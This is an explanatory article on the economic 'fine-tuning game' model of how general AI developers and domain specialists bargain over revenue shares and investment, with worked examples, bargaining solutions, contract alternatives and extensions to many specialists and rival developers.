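# Fine-tuning games: how AI developers and specialist firms divide work and revenue

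## The two kinds of firm and the rules of the game

The fine-tuning game is a model from economic theory of how separate firms build and sell one AI product. The generalist (G) makes a general-purpose model, such as a large language model. The specialist (D, for "domain specialist") adapts it to a particular field, such as medical screening, and brings it to customers there. Each firm depends on the other's spending, because the specialist needs a model to adapt and the model brings in no revenue in that field until it is adapted. The firms must agree on how to divide the revenue before either spends anything.

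Benjamin Laufer of Cornell Tech, Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University set out the game in *Fine-tuning Games*, an August 2023 preprint (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023). A shorter version under the same title appeared at the ACM Web Conference in Singapore in May 2024 (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2024). It keeps the full analysis of one generalist and one specialist, but leaves the bargaining with many specialists and the proofs of the lesser results to the preprint. The preprint, which they revised in December 2024, has explicit formulas for any number of specialists.

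Laufer and colleagues study this arrangement partly because of its bearing on regulation. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, a talk at a 2023 workshop on machine learning and regulation, Kleinberg argued that nobody can sort out responsibility among several producers without a reasonable account of what motivates each one. Laufer and colleagues also mention cloud computing, 3D printing and digital marketplaces, where one company builds something general and others make it useful.

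In machine learning, "fine-tuning" usually means further training an existing model on data from one field. In the game, it means any costly work by which a specialist improves the model for its field, including collecting data and testing the result. That work can be large. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot described an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that a Cursor executive put the base model's share of the total computing at about a quarter. By that estimate, Cursor, the specialist, used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, the generalist.

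### Order of play and profits

The game has three stages. First, G and D bargain over δ, the fraction of revenue that will go to G, with the remaining 1 − δ going to D. G then spends money to bring the model to a performance level α₀. Finally, D spends money to bring it from α₀ to α₁, the performance that customers get. Performance is a single number that represents everything customers will pay for.

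Revenue, r(α₁), rises with the final performance. Unless they say otherwise, Laufer and colleagues set revenue equal to performance, so that a product with performance 25 earns 25. Each firm's profit is its share of the revenue minus its own costs:

U_G = δr(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)

U_D = (1 − δ)r(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀)

The function φ₀ gives G's cost of getting from nothing to α₀, and φ₁ gives D's cost of getting from α₀ to α₁. A firm that does nothing has no costs. The firms share only revenue, and each pays all its own costs, although Laufer and colleagues often call this "profit-sharing".

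If the firms fail to agree on δ, both get zero. With a single specialist, either firm can block the whole product, so even a firm with much higher costs than its partner has some bargaining power.

A small tree diagram in the paper shows one run of the game. The firms can agree on any share from 0 to 1, or on no deal, and they settle on δ = 0.8, which gives G 80% of the revenue and D 20%. G's possible performance levels include 0, 4, 21 and 90, and G chooses 21. D can then sell the model as it is or improve it to 25, 26 or 28, and D chooses 25. Revenue is 25, of which G receives 20 and D receives 5, before each firm subtracts its costs.

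G supplied 21 of the 25 units of performance in this run, or 84%, and received 80% of the money. The two figures are close by accident, since the rules don't tie a firm's share to its contribution. Laufer and colleagues warn that dividing the money in proportion to contribution can lead to a worse product than other divisions would.

### Solving from the last move back

The diagram doesn't show costs, so it doesn't explain why G stops at 21 and D at 25. Suppose G's cost is α₀²/52.5 and D's cost is (α₁ − α₀)²/40. Both are quadratic, so each further unit of performance costs more than the last. With these numbers, the choices in the diagram are the best available to the two firms.

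We can see this by starting with D, which moves last and can no longer change δ or α₀. D keeps 0.2 of each extra unit of revenue. After D has added x units of performance, a little more costs x/20 per unit, which reaches 0.2 when x is 4. Further improvement earns D more than it costs up to that point and less beyond it, so D adds 4 units. With this cost function, D adds 4 units regardless of how good G's model is.

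G can work out in advance that the final product will have performance α₀ + 4 and that it will keep 0.8 of each unit it adds itself. Its next unit costs α₀/26.25, so it stops at α₀ = 21, where that cost reaches 0.8. G spends 8.4 in total and D spends 0.4, which leaves G with a profit of 11.6 and D with 4.6.

Economists call this method backward induction. It leads to a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of choices in which the player moving at each stage does what is best for it from then on. This rules out empty promises. D might promise to add 10 units so that G will accept a smaller share, but G knows that D will stop at 4 when its turn comes.

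The same calculation works for any other value of δ. It turns each possible split into a pair of profits, and when the firms sit down to bargain in the first stage, these pairs are what they are choosing among. With the costs above, four of the splits come out like this:

| G's share (δ) | G hands over (α₀) | Final performance (α₁) | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 20.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
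| 0.2 | 5.3 | 21.3 | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.8 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 11.6 | 4.6 |

### Which splits the firms might agree on

If G's share rises from 0.1 to 0.2, both firms earn more, because G now has a reason to build a better model. One split Pareto-dominates another if at least one firm earns more under it and neither earns less, so 0.2 Pareto-dominates 0.1. An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no other agreement dominates it, and two sensible firms should not settle for less. The other three splits in the table are Pareto-optimal, and moving between them always helps one firm at the expense of the other.

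Laufer and colleagues prove a general result about which agreements are Pareto-optimal. Suppose that, as δ goes from 0 to 1, each firm's profit rises to a single peak and then falls, or only rises, or only falls. The Pareto-optimal agreements are then the splits between one firm's favourite and the other's at which both firms earn more than they would with no deal. If no such split exists, the firms do best to walk away. In the example, D's favourite share for G is about 0.19 and G's favourite is the whole revenue, so nearly every split above 0.19 is Pareto-optimal. Pareto optimality doesn't determine which split in this wide range the firms should choose.

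The mathematician John Nash had taken up this difficulty decades earlier in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). He considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way, and who each get a payoff of zero if they do not cooperate. He assumed that both are rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows the other's preferences. He then set conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other possible agreement should be better for both people. The agreement should treat them alike when their positions are alike. And if they would choose it from many possible agreements, they should still choose it when some of the others are no longer available. Nash showed that only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the agreement with the largest product of the two gains.

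His own example has two men, Bill and Jack, bartering small possessions. Under the rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Bill still trades it. If he had kept it, the gains would have been 14 and 4, which have a larger sum but a smaller product (56). The rule therefore makes the total gain slightly smaller but increases the gain of the man who benefits less.

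Such a rule is called a bargaining solution. Laufer and colleagues consider several besides Nash's product, including the utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of the two profits, and the egalitarian rule, which maximizes the smaller profit. They call all such rules normative, describing them as "neither binding rules nor descriptive observations". Nash's own language was closer to prediction, since he wanted to determine what each party should expect to get.

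The table gives some support to the more cautious reading. An even split does better than 80/20 by all three rules. The sum of the profits is 17.3 against 16.2, the smaller profit is 8.3 against 4.6, and the product is about 75 against 53. But G earns 3.3 less under the even split, and a generalist in a strong position has no reason to accept it just because it scores better on these rules. So the game gives a definite forecast of what each firm will invest for any given δ, but only a range for δ itself and some principled ways of choosing within that range. It does not determine which contract two actual companies would sign.

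### What the game takes for granted

Both firms know both cost functions. This is a strong assumption, because a developer may not know what its next model will cost to train and is even less likely to know what a hospital software company will spend on adapting it. Backward induction depends heavily on this assumption, since G chooses α₀ by working out what D will do next. The game also has no randomness, so a firm that pays for a given performance gets it.

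The game has only one generalist, G, so the specialist, D, has no rival offer to bargain with and earns nothing without a deal. In the basic game G also earns nothing without a deal, though Laufer and colleagues note that a generalist might earn something even when the specialist stays out. A developer that sells its own chatbot to the public, for example, would lose less from a failed negotiation and would probably hold out for more.

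Revenue depends only on the final performance, not on which firm did the work or on competing products. The contract sets only δ and includes no fixed fees, so the firms cannot transfer money without also changing how much each wants to invest. In Nash's simpler case, where the parties can transfer money freely, his rule has them first maximize the total and then take equal profits.

Finally, the firms fix δ before either invests and do not renegotiate it. This is the formal order of play, although both versions of the paper also contain a sentence in which G offers the technology to D after investing in it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also puts the bargain first when it adds a regulator to the game. Actual deals can follow a different order. Cursor started from a model that Moonshot had already released as open source, so the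 two companies probably agreed any terms after Moonshot had invested.

The timing separates the game from the hold-up problem. *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2001) describes a seller who invests first and bargains over the price afterwards. By then the money has been spent, and a buyer with all the bargaining power can leave the seller with no return on it. A seller who expects this will invest too little or nothing. Much the same could happen to G if the contract were incomplete and D could reopen it. Once G had spent 8.4 to reach a performance of 21, D could threaten to walk away unless it got more than 20%.

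A binding δ removes that danger, but the two firms still invest less than would be best for them together, because each pays the full cost of every unit it adds and keeps only part of the revenue. With the costs used above, a single company that owned both stages and kept all the revenue would raise the product's performance to 46.25, compared with 25 for two separate firms splitting revenue 80/20.

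## One developer and one specialist: who invests and who gets paid

The cost functions behind those figures are α₀²/52.5 and (α₁ − α₀)²/40. Laufer and colleagues solve the general case, in which G pays c₀α₀² and D pays c₁(α₁ − α₀)² for positive cost parameters c₀ and c₁. The firm with the higher parameter pays more for the same improvement. G had a slight cost advantage in the earlier figures, but the bargain is more interesting when D has the advantage. With c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0.5, D can make any given improvement at half of G's cost.

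### How much each firm invests

The method is the same as before, with symbols in place of numbers. Once D has added x units of performance, its next unit costs 2c₁x, and D stops when that reaches 1 − δ. G's next unit costs 2c₀α₀, and G stops when that reaches δ. The equilibrium is

α₀ = δ/(2c₀)

α₁ = α₀ + (1 − δ)/(2c₁)

When costs are quadratic, each firm's investment is proportional to its share of the revenue. Theorem 3.1 in the paper extends the solution to costs with any exponent k above 1. A firm with share s and cost parameter c contributes (s/(kc)) raised to the power 1/(k − 1).

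With quadratic costs, these investments lead to the following profits:

U_G = δ²/(4c₀) + δ(1 − δ)/(2c₁)

U_D = (1 − δ)²/(4c₁) + δ(1 − δ)/(2c₀)

In each line, the first term is what the firm earns on its own work after paying for it. The second term is its share of the revenue from the other firm's work, which it doesn't pay for. This term is largest at an even split. If G takes more than half, it gets a larger share of D's contribution, but that contribution shrinks proportionally faster than G's share grows.

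For c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0.5, the formulas reduce to U_G = δ − 0.75δ² and U_D = (1 − δ)/2. G's profit peaks at δ = 2/3, while D's profit falls steadily as δ rises from 0.

### The range of sensible agreements

Theorem 2.1 in the paper is the earlier result that Pareto-optimal agreements lie between the two firms' favourite shares. The proof has three cases. If δ is below both favourite shares, both profits rise with δ, so a slightly higher δ helps both firms. If δ is above both, a slightly lower δ helps both. If δ is between them, raising it increases one firm's profit and reduces the other's, and lowering it does the reverse, so any change hurts one of the firms.

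In the example, this leaves every share from 0 to 2/3. If G took more than 2/3, it would earn less. At δ = 0.8, G would earn 0.32 and D would earn 0.1, compared with 0.333 and 0.167 at δ = 2/3.

The theorem assumes single-peaked profits, which Laufer and colleagues prove separately for cost exponents of at least 2. The slope of each profit curve starts out positive and is a concave function of the firm's share, so it can cross zero only once. For exponents below 2, their simulations suggest that profits can fail to be single-peaked.

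The theorem's condition can fail, as is easy to check by hand. When both exponents are 1.5 and c₁ is half of c₀, G's profit rises until its share is about 0.35, falls until about 0.88, and then rises again. D's profit falls throughout here, so the sensible agreements still lie between the two firms' preferred shares, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

### Six ways to pick a share

Laufer and colleagues consider six ways to choose a single share from the range. In two of them, one firm has all the bargaining power, and this "powerful" G or D sets the δ that maximizes its own profit. The other four are compromises: the utilitarian rule (listed in the table as "largest sum"), the egalitarian rule, the Nash rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The last, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each firm the same fraction of the most it could earn under any Pareto-optimal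 agreement.

The table gives the general formulas for quadratic costs, then the results for c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0.5. Laufer and colleagues found the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky shares numerically because the general expressions are too unwieldy to be useful.

| Rule | Formula for G's share | δ | Final performance | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D dictates | 0 if c₁ < c₀, otherwise (c₁ − c₀)/(2c₁ − c₀) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |
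| Kalai–Smorodinsky | numerical | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.233 | 0.350 |
| Largest sum | c₁/(c₀ + c₁) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Nash | numerical | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.270 | 0.311 |
| Egalitarian | [2c₀ − c₁ − √(c₀² − c₀c₁ + c₁²)] / [3(c₀ − c₁)] | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| G dictates | c₀/(2c₀ − c₁) if c₁ < c₀, otherwise 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The egalitarian formula breaks down when the two cost parameters are equal, and the answer in that case is an even split.

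The four compromises all produce a total profit of about 0.58, so the choice among them mostly determines how the two firms split it. The choice affects customers a little more than it affects total profit, since performance ranges from 0.79 to 0.85. The Kalai–Smorodinsky share gives the highest performance of the four, although another share gives the largest total profit. Laufer and colleagues report the same ordering whenever the two firms' costs are fairly similar, with c₁/c₀ between roughly 0.5 and 2.5.

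### Why a firm with all the power still shares

If G dictates the split in the example, it could take all the revenue, but it earns more by leaving D a third. If G took everything, D would sell the model without improving it, and G would earn 0.25 from its own work. When D gets a third, it adds 1/3 of a unit of performance, and G earns 0.333.

When G sets the split, it gives D a larger share as D's work becomes cheaper. As c₁/c₀ approaches 0, nearly all the improvement comes from D, and G's profit is close to δ(1 − δ)/(2c₁). This is highest at δ = 1/2, so G keeps only about half of the revenue even though it could take more. When G is the cheaper firm, it takes all the revenue and does all the work itself. The formulas are symmetrical, so if D sets the split, it also keeps about half when its costs are far higher than G's.

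As c₁/c₀ approaches 0, G's share of the revenue under the compromise rules tends to 1/3 (egalitarian), 1/4 (Nash), 1/5 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) and 0 (largest-sum). G adds almost nothing to the product in this limit, but the first three rules still give it a share because it can block the deal.

G may not be able to block the deal in such a case. At δ = 0 in the example, G invests nothing, while D raises performance from 0 to 1 and earns 0.5. If D could do this without a contract, it would refuse to give G any share, because D's profit only falls as δ rises. The game rules this out by giving D zero if the talks fail. That makes sense for a hospital software company that could never train a language model of its own, but such a company would not have a cost function that let it start from nothing so cheaply. The formulas are therefore least convincing when c₁ is well below c₀ and G's contribution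 is small.

Laufer and colleagues compare a powerful firm that shares revenue to Apple with its App Store. Apple lets outside developers write software for the iPhone, which makes the phone more useful and brings in revenue that Apple and the developers split. Apple earns higher profits and has a better product than if it had done all the work itself.

The comparison explains why Apple shares revenue, but not how much. With quadratic costs, a dictating G never takes less than half. Apple's standard commission was 30%, and the company is cutting it to 26% in the European Union, according to The Irish Times' *Apple introduces App Store changes* (2026). Other cost functions could produce figures like these. If D's cost exponent is 1.5, a dictating G takes one third when D's costs are very low. But the recent change in the commission had little to do with anyone's costs. Apple (2026) announced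 the new terms, in effect from 1 October, as a settlement of its disagreements with the European Commission. Apple also sells the phones, so it gains from good apps beyond its share of their revenue.

### The share that gives the best product

Customers care about α₁, not how the firms divide the money. In the conference version, Laufer and colleagues treat the share that maximizes performance as a bargaining solution, and suggest that performance can serve as a proxy for the total benefit to society. The longer version uses this share only as a baseline for comparison. That seems better, because maximizing performance ignores what it costs and whether both firms would accept the resulting share.

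With quadratic costs, performance is highest when the firm with lower costs gets all the revenue. Each firm's investment is proportional to its share, so moving one percentage point of revenue from G to D always changes performance by the same amount. If moving one point raises performance, moving all of G's share raises it the most. In the example, δ = 0 gives a performance of 1, the highest in the table, and leaves G with no revenue. If the costs are equal, every split gives the same performance.

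Higher exponents change this. With cubic costs, a firm's investment grows with the square root of its share, so each extra point of revenue adds less investment than the one before. Performance is therefore highest when both firms get a share. For c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0.5, it peaks at 1.0 when δ = 1/3, compared with about 0.82 if D gets everything. Laufer and colleagues call the all-or-nothing answer unique to the quadratic case. Higher exponents do rule it out, but it also gives the best performance for exponents between 1 and 2, where a firm's investment grows faster than its share.

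### Revenue sharing compared with a single firm

Laufer and colleagues call the share with the largest total profit the "vertical monopoly" and ask the reader to imagine that one entity controls both firms. In their calculation, though, the entity controls only the share, δ, while G and D each still choose their own investment based on their own profit.

An actual single owner would also choose the investments. Because it would keep all the revenue, it would invest in each stage until the next unit of performance cost 1. For c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0.5, it would bring the general model to 0.5 and add 1 in the specialist stage, for a final performance of 1.5. After costs of 0.25 and 0.5, its profit would be 0.75. Under the best split, G keeps a third of the revenue and stops at 1/6, while D keeps two thirds and adds 2/3. Performance is then 5/6, and the two profits sum to about 0.583.

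Each firm invests less than a single owner would because it keeps only part of the revenue from its own work. Raising δ would bring G's investment closer to the single owner's but push D's further away. The largest-sum share minimizes the combined loss, reducing it to 1/(4(c₀ + c₁)), or about 0.167 in the example. As a fraction of the single owner's profit, this loss is greatest, at 25%, when the two firms have equal costs, and it shrinks towards zero as their costs move apart. "Vertical monopoly" is therefore a good description only when one firm's costs are so much lower that it does almost all the work, so "utilitarian", which Laufer and colleagues also use, is the safer name.

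Customers lose proportionally more than the firms do. In the example, performance is 44% lower than under a single owner, but total profit is only 22% lower, because the last units of performance are barely worth what they cost.

### What other contracts could do

Economists have studied this kind of loss in partnerships. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed the free riding that arises when members of a team divide all of its output among themselves. "Moral hazard" here means that people can hold back effort because the contract can't specify it. Holmstrom's central theorem is that no sharing rule can lead every member to make the efficient effort if members choose their efforts separately, their pay can depend only on the team's total output, and the payments always add up to that output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof.

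With percentage shares, a member makes the efficient effort only if it keeps the whole of each extra unit of output, and two firms can't each keep 100%. Border's proof also covers rules with sudden jumps in pay. If output falls a little, nobody knows who slacked off, so every member's pay has to fall by at least as much as the slacker saved. The total cut in pay would then exceed the fall in output, which is impossible if total pay always equals output.

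A team can avoid this problem by agreeing to forfeit money if output falls short. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise, so even a small lapse costs every member the full sum. Somebody outside the team has to keep the forfeited money. Holmstrom concluded that this gives firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate an advantage over partnerships.

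In the fine-tuning game, unlike in Holmstrom's setting, D sees G's model before investing. Strausz, in *Moral Hazard in Sequential Teams*, shows that when later team members observe what earlier ones did, some sharing rules pay out exactly the team's output and still lead to efficient production. So the gap between 0.583 and 0.75 results from splitting revenue by fixed percentages, and a better contract between the same two firms could close it.

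*Sequential Investments and Options to Own* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1998) describes such a contract for two parties who invest in turn. The party that invests first owns the business, and the other has an option to buy it at a price fixed in advance. Their example is the German telecommunications company Arcor. Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, held 50.2% of Arcor in 1997 and was to build its cable network. A consortium of Mannesmann, AT&T and Unisource had an option to raise its stake to 74.9% in 1999 at a set price. The consortium would want to buy only if the network was good enough, which gave Deutsche Bahn a strong reason to build it well.

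The same idea works in the example. Suppose G owns all the revenue at first, and D can buy it for 1 after seeing the model. After buying, D would add 1 unit of performance at a cost of 0.5, so the purchase is worthwhile if α₀ is at least 0.5. If G invests less than that, D declines and G is left with an unadapted model that earns at most 0.25 after costs. If G invests more, it spends more but receives the same price. G therefore brings the model to exactly 0.5, and the two firms reach the single owner's performance of 1.5 and total profit of 0.75. G gets all of the profit at this price, but could pay D something at signing.

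Even a plain fee, which the game leaves out, would help a little. If a fee could divide the profit, a G that dictates the terms would lower its share from 2/3 to 1/3 and charge D up to 1/3 in advance. G would earn about 0.583 instead of 0.333, and performance would rise from 0.67 to 0.83. This still falls short of the single owner's result. A regulator could also raise investment by requiring a minimum from each firm, which is closer to the approach in Laufer and colleagues' later work.

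Percentage shares are nonetheless common in practice. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, attribute them to the need to motivate both sides of a deal. In franchising, the royalty gives the parent company a reason to advertise and protect the brand, and the rest of the revenue gives the local operator a reason to run the outlet well. Their model shows that a simple percentage can be an optimal contract and that tailoring the terms to each partner may bring little or no benefit. Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, point out that this result depends on the two efforts affecting output through one combined quantity. In the fine-tuning game, that quantity is performance, which is the sum of what the two firms add.

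Carroll and Bolte favor percentages for a different reason. Percentages still work when the parties know little about each other. In one version of their model, the first party decides whether to supply an input, and the second party then acts on it in ways the contract's designer can't fully foresee. The best contract is a constant share plus a fixed fee. If the second party gets a quarter of the output and can be sure of earning 1,000, the first party can count on at least 3,000, whatever the second party does.

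The option contract in the example lacks this protection. The price of 1 is right only if both firms know that c₁ is 0.5. If D's cost parameter turns out to be 1 after G has brought the model to 0.5, owning the revenue is worth only 0.75 to D, so D declines to buy. Unless the firms renegotiate, the model reaches the market without any adaptation and the total profit is 0.25. If the firms had instead agreed to give G a third of the revenue, D would still add 1/3 of a unit of performance, and the total profit would be about 0.36.

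## Many specialists: who adapts, who resells and who stays out

A general-purpose model can serve medicine, law and customer support, and G pays to build it only once. Laufer and colleagues therefore extend the game to n specialists, D₁ to Dₙ, each in its own field. The firms bargain, G brings the model to α₀, and each specialist Dᵢ then decides whether to take it and how far to improve it. A specialist that refuses a deal can no longer stop the whole product, because G loses only that field and continues with the others.

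The firms can bargain over one common share, δ, or G can negotiate a separate share, δᵢ, with each specialist. A common share is like a published price, while separate shares let the price depend on the customer.

### One model, many sources of revenue

With quadratic costs and a common share, G raises the model's general performance to nδ/(2c₀), n times the level it would choose for one specialist at the same share. Each specialist still adds (1 − δ)/(2cᵢ). An extra unit of general performance now raises revenue in every field, so it makes sense to give G a larger share as the number of fields grows. The table shows this for c₀ = 1 and cᵢ = 0.5 for every specialist.

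| Number of specialists | G's share, largest sum | G's share, G dictates | G's share, a specialist dictates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.44 |

A lone specialist with all the bargaining power gives G nothing. A specialist that is one of ten would choose to give G 44%, because the other nine would give the same percentage and the combined payments would fund a much better model. The correct formula for this share is (ncᵢ − c₀)/(2ncᵢ − c₀), or zero if ncᵢ is no more than c₀. The paper prints twice this value, apparently because of an algebra error.

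G also takes on more of the work. Under the largest-sum rule with one specialist, G brings the model to 0.17 and the specialist adds 0.67. With ten specialists, G brings it to 4.17 and each specialist adds only 0.17.

### A gap in the range of sensible shares

With one specialist and single-peaked profits, the Pareto-optimal shares form an unbroken range, but the range can have a gap when several specialists have a common share. For that case, Theorem 4.1 in the paper excludes any share at which G loses money, and any share that the firms could raise or lower slightly to help G without hurting a specialist that is still taking part.

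Suppose G's profit rises until δ reaches 0.8. D₁ has high fixed costs, so its profit falls as δ rises and it drops out at 0.3. D₂'s profit peaks at 0.4. Below 0.3, raising δ helps G and hurts D₁, so these shares are Pareto-optimal. Between 0.3 and 0.4, D₁ is out and both remaining firms gain from a higher δ, so these shares are not Pareto-optimal. Between 0.4 and 0.8, raising δ helps G and hurts D₂, so the shares are Pareto-optimal again. The firms therefore have to choose between a share below 0.3 that keeps D₁ in and a share of at least 0.4 without it.

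The theorem assumes that G's profit has a single peak across the whole range, which is hard to reconcile with a specialist leaving. When D₁ drops out, G loses its share of D₁'s revenue, so G's profit falls suddenly before rising again. G also invests less when it serves fewer fields, which hurts D₂. These effects hardly matter if D₁'s field is small, but if it is large, both remaining firms may prefer a share just below 0.3, and the upper range can shrink or disappear.

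### Separate shares

When each specialist has its own share, G's investment depends on the sum of the shares, so each specialist would like to pay nothing while the others give G all their revenue. With two specialists and the costs used above, D₁ would earn 1.0 under this deal, compared with 0.5 if it were the only specialist and paid nothing.

Laufer and colleagues find the Pareto-optimal combinations numerically, by maximizing many weighted sums of the firms' profits. The computation grows exponentially with the number of specialists, and the method can miss some agreements if the set of attainable profits isn't convex. They plot an example with c₀ = 1, c₂ = 0.5 and a varying c₁, in which some bargaining solutions are all-or-nothing.

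If c₁ is 1.5 or more, the largest-sum rule gives G all of D₁'s revenue and a third of D₂'s. D₁'s work costs so much that the sum is larger when G gets D₁'s revenue. G and D₂ each earn 0.67, while D₁ earns nothing and has no reason to sign unless somebody pays it to.

When c₁ is low, the egalitarian rule can go to the other extreme and give G none of a specialist's revenue. At c₁ = 0.1, G gets half of D₁'s revenue and none of D₂'s. G earns 1.31 overall, and each specialist earns 0.75. Laufer and colleagues describe the generalist as receiving nothing in such cases, but that is true only in D₂'s field.

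### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

With quadratic costs, a specialist that doesn't improve the model has no costs. In practice it may have to connect the model to a hospital's records or get legal approval before it can sell anything. Theorem 4.2 allows for such fixed costs. It takes α₀ and δᵢ as given and applies two tests to a specialist that has not yet improved the model:

- **Fixed-cost test:** the specialist's share of revenue from the unimproved model is more than its fixed cost, or (1 − δᵢ)rᵢ(α₀) > φᵢ(α₀; α₀).
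- **First-improvement test:** a small improvement adds more to its share of revenue than to its costs, or (1 − δᵢ)rᵢ′(α₀) > φᵢ′(α₀; α₀), where the prime marks the change per unit of performance.

A specialist that passes both tests is a contributor, which improves the model before selling it. One that passes only the fixed-cost test is a free-rider, which sells the model as it is. One that fails both is an abstainer, which declines the deal. If a specialist passes only the first-improvement test, the tests don't determine the outcome. It would lose money selling the unimproved model, and improving the model would reduce the loss, but perhaps not by enough to make a profit.

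In an example that is not from the paper, α₀ = 2, δ = 0.5 and revenue equals performance. Improving the model by e costs the specialist F + m·e + e², where F is the fixed cost and m is the cost per unit of the very first improvement. The specialist keeps 1 in revenue from the unimproved model and 0.5 from each unit of improvement.

| F | m | Passes fixed-cost test | Passes first-improvement test | Outcome | Profit |
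|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | yes | yes | contributes | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | yes | no | free-rides | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | no | no | abstains | 0 |
| 1.02 | 0.1 | no | yes | contributes | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | no | yes | abstains | 0 |

When m is 0.1, the specialist's best improvement is 0.2, which adds 0.04 to its profit. This is enough to make a product with a fixed cost of 1.02 viable, but not one with a fixed cost of 1.5.

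The theorem assumes that the specialist's profit has a single peak as its investment rises. That assumption could fail in medicine, where a small improvement may be worthless and a large one may win regulatory approval. The first-improvement test would then wrongly label a potential contributor as a free-rider or an abstainer.

The paper's bargaining formulas assume purely quadratic costs, under which no specialist free-rides when δ is below 1. The first improvement costs almost nothing, so every specialist makes at least a small one. Free-riding requires a significant upfront cost, such as hiring a data team. "Free-rider" is also a harsh name for a firm that hands over half its revenue, and "reseller" would be equally accurate.

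### Uneven uptake

These types help explain why some industries adopt a technology quickly and others don't. In the example, the firm with F = 1.5 and m = 0.8 would start reselling the model if the model's performance rose above 3. A better general-purpose model can therefore bring in new fields even if no specialist adapts it. Raising G's share has the opposite effect, and an increase from 50% to 80% would make even the firm in the first row abstain. Setting a separate share for each field would let G charge less in those that are close to dropping out.

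Open models provide some evidence on adaptation. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced how nearly two million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, descend from one another. The family trees vary widely in size and structure, so adaptation is uneven there too. They also found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to descendant, often in breach of the parent's terms, which is a problem for a theory that assumes contracts are binding.

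The site can't show how common each type of specialist is, because resellers may publish nothing, abstainers have nothing to publish, and many contributors aren't selling a product. Testing the theorem would require data on the costs and revenues of firms that considered a model, including those that turned it down.

The game leaves out competition, so we also can't use it to predict how many firms a field will support or what will happen when a rival developer arrives.

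### A rival developer and lock-in

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) adds a rival generalist in a two-period model. At the start, G sets a fee per use and decides how open to make its AI model, for example by publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces. The specialist then adapts the AI model. In the second period, the rival offers another one at a low fee, and the specialist chooses between the two.

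Alibaba resembles this G. It publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models in August 2026.

The specialist learns to adapt G's model more cheaply by using it, and in the basic version none of this experience carries over to the rival's model, which gives the specialist a reason to stay with G. Openness makes switching easier, because published tools and configurations also make the rival's model cheaper to adapt. The specialist stays with G if kQ₁ ≥ η₁, where Q₁ is its investment in the first period, k is the strength of learning and η₁ is the openness of G's model.

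G then has three strategies. The table uses values from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, in which the specialist earns 5 per use and openness can't exceed 1.5, and its ranges follow from their formulas.

| Strength of learning (k) | G's strategy | First fee per use | Openness | Supplier in second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.19 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | rival |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | G |
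| 0.24 to 0.27 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | G |

When learning is weak, G charges the high fee while it can and lets the specialist leave. When learning is stronger, G keeps the specialist by restricting openness. When learning is stronger still, G cuts the fee so that the specialist uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it. A rule requiring full openness would end this last strategy, and G would go back to the high fee. Xu and colleagues show that total welfare can fall as a result.

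Because the specialist earns a fixed amount per use here, the fee is equivalent to a revenue share. A fee of 2.5 is a 50% share, and a fee of 0.5 is 10%. The prospect of a rival can therefore greatly reduce G's share, but only if G expects to earn the money back later.

Competition also changes the case for a merger. In the fine-tuning game, a single owner always produces at least as much total profit as two firms. Xu and colleagues' merged firm also gains from removing the internal fee, but it must keep using G's model even when the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. With the values above, a merger raises the two firms' joint profit if k is above about 0.12 but benefits users only if k is above about 0.17, so between those values the firms would want to merge even though their users would lose.

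These thresholds are illustrative, not estimates of any real market. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring k by giving the same new task to teams with different amounts of experience with a model. Their result also depends on how portable that experience is, since a specialist that can take its skills to a rival is harder to keep.

### Specialists that compete with each other

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) keeps one generalist but has two specialists compete for customers. Its example is Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both sell legal assistants built on OpenAI models. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions for fine-tuning.

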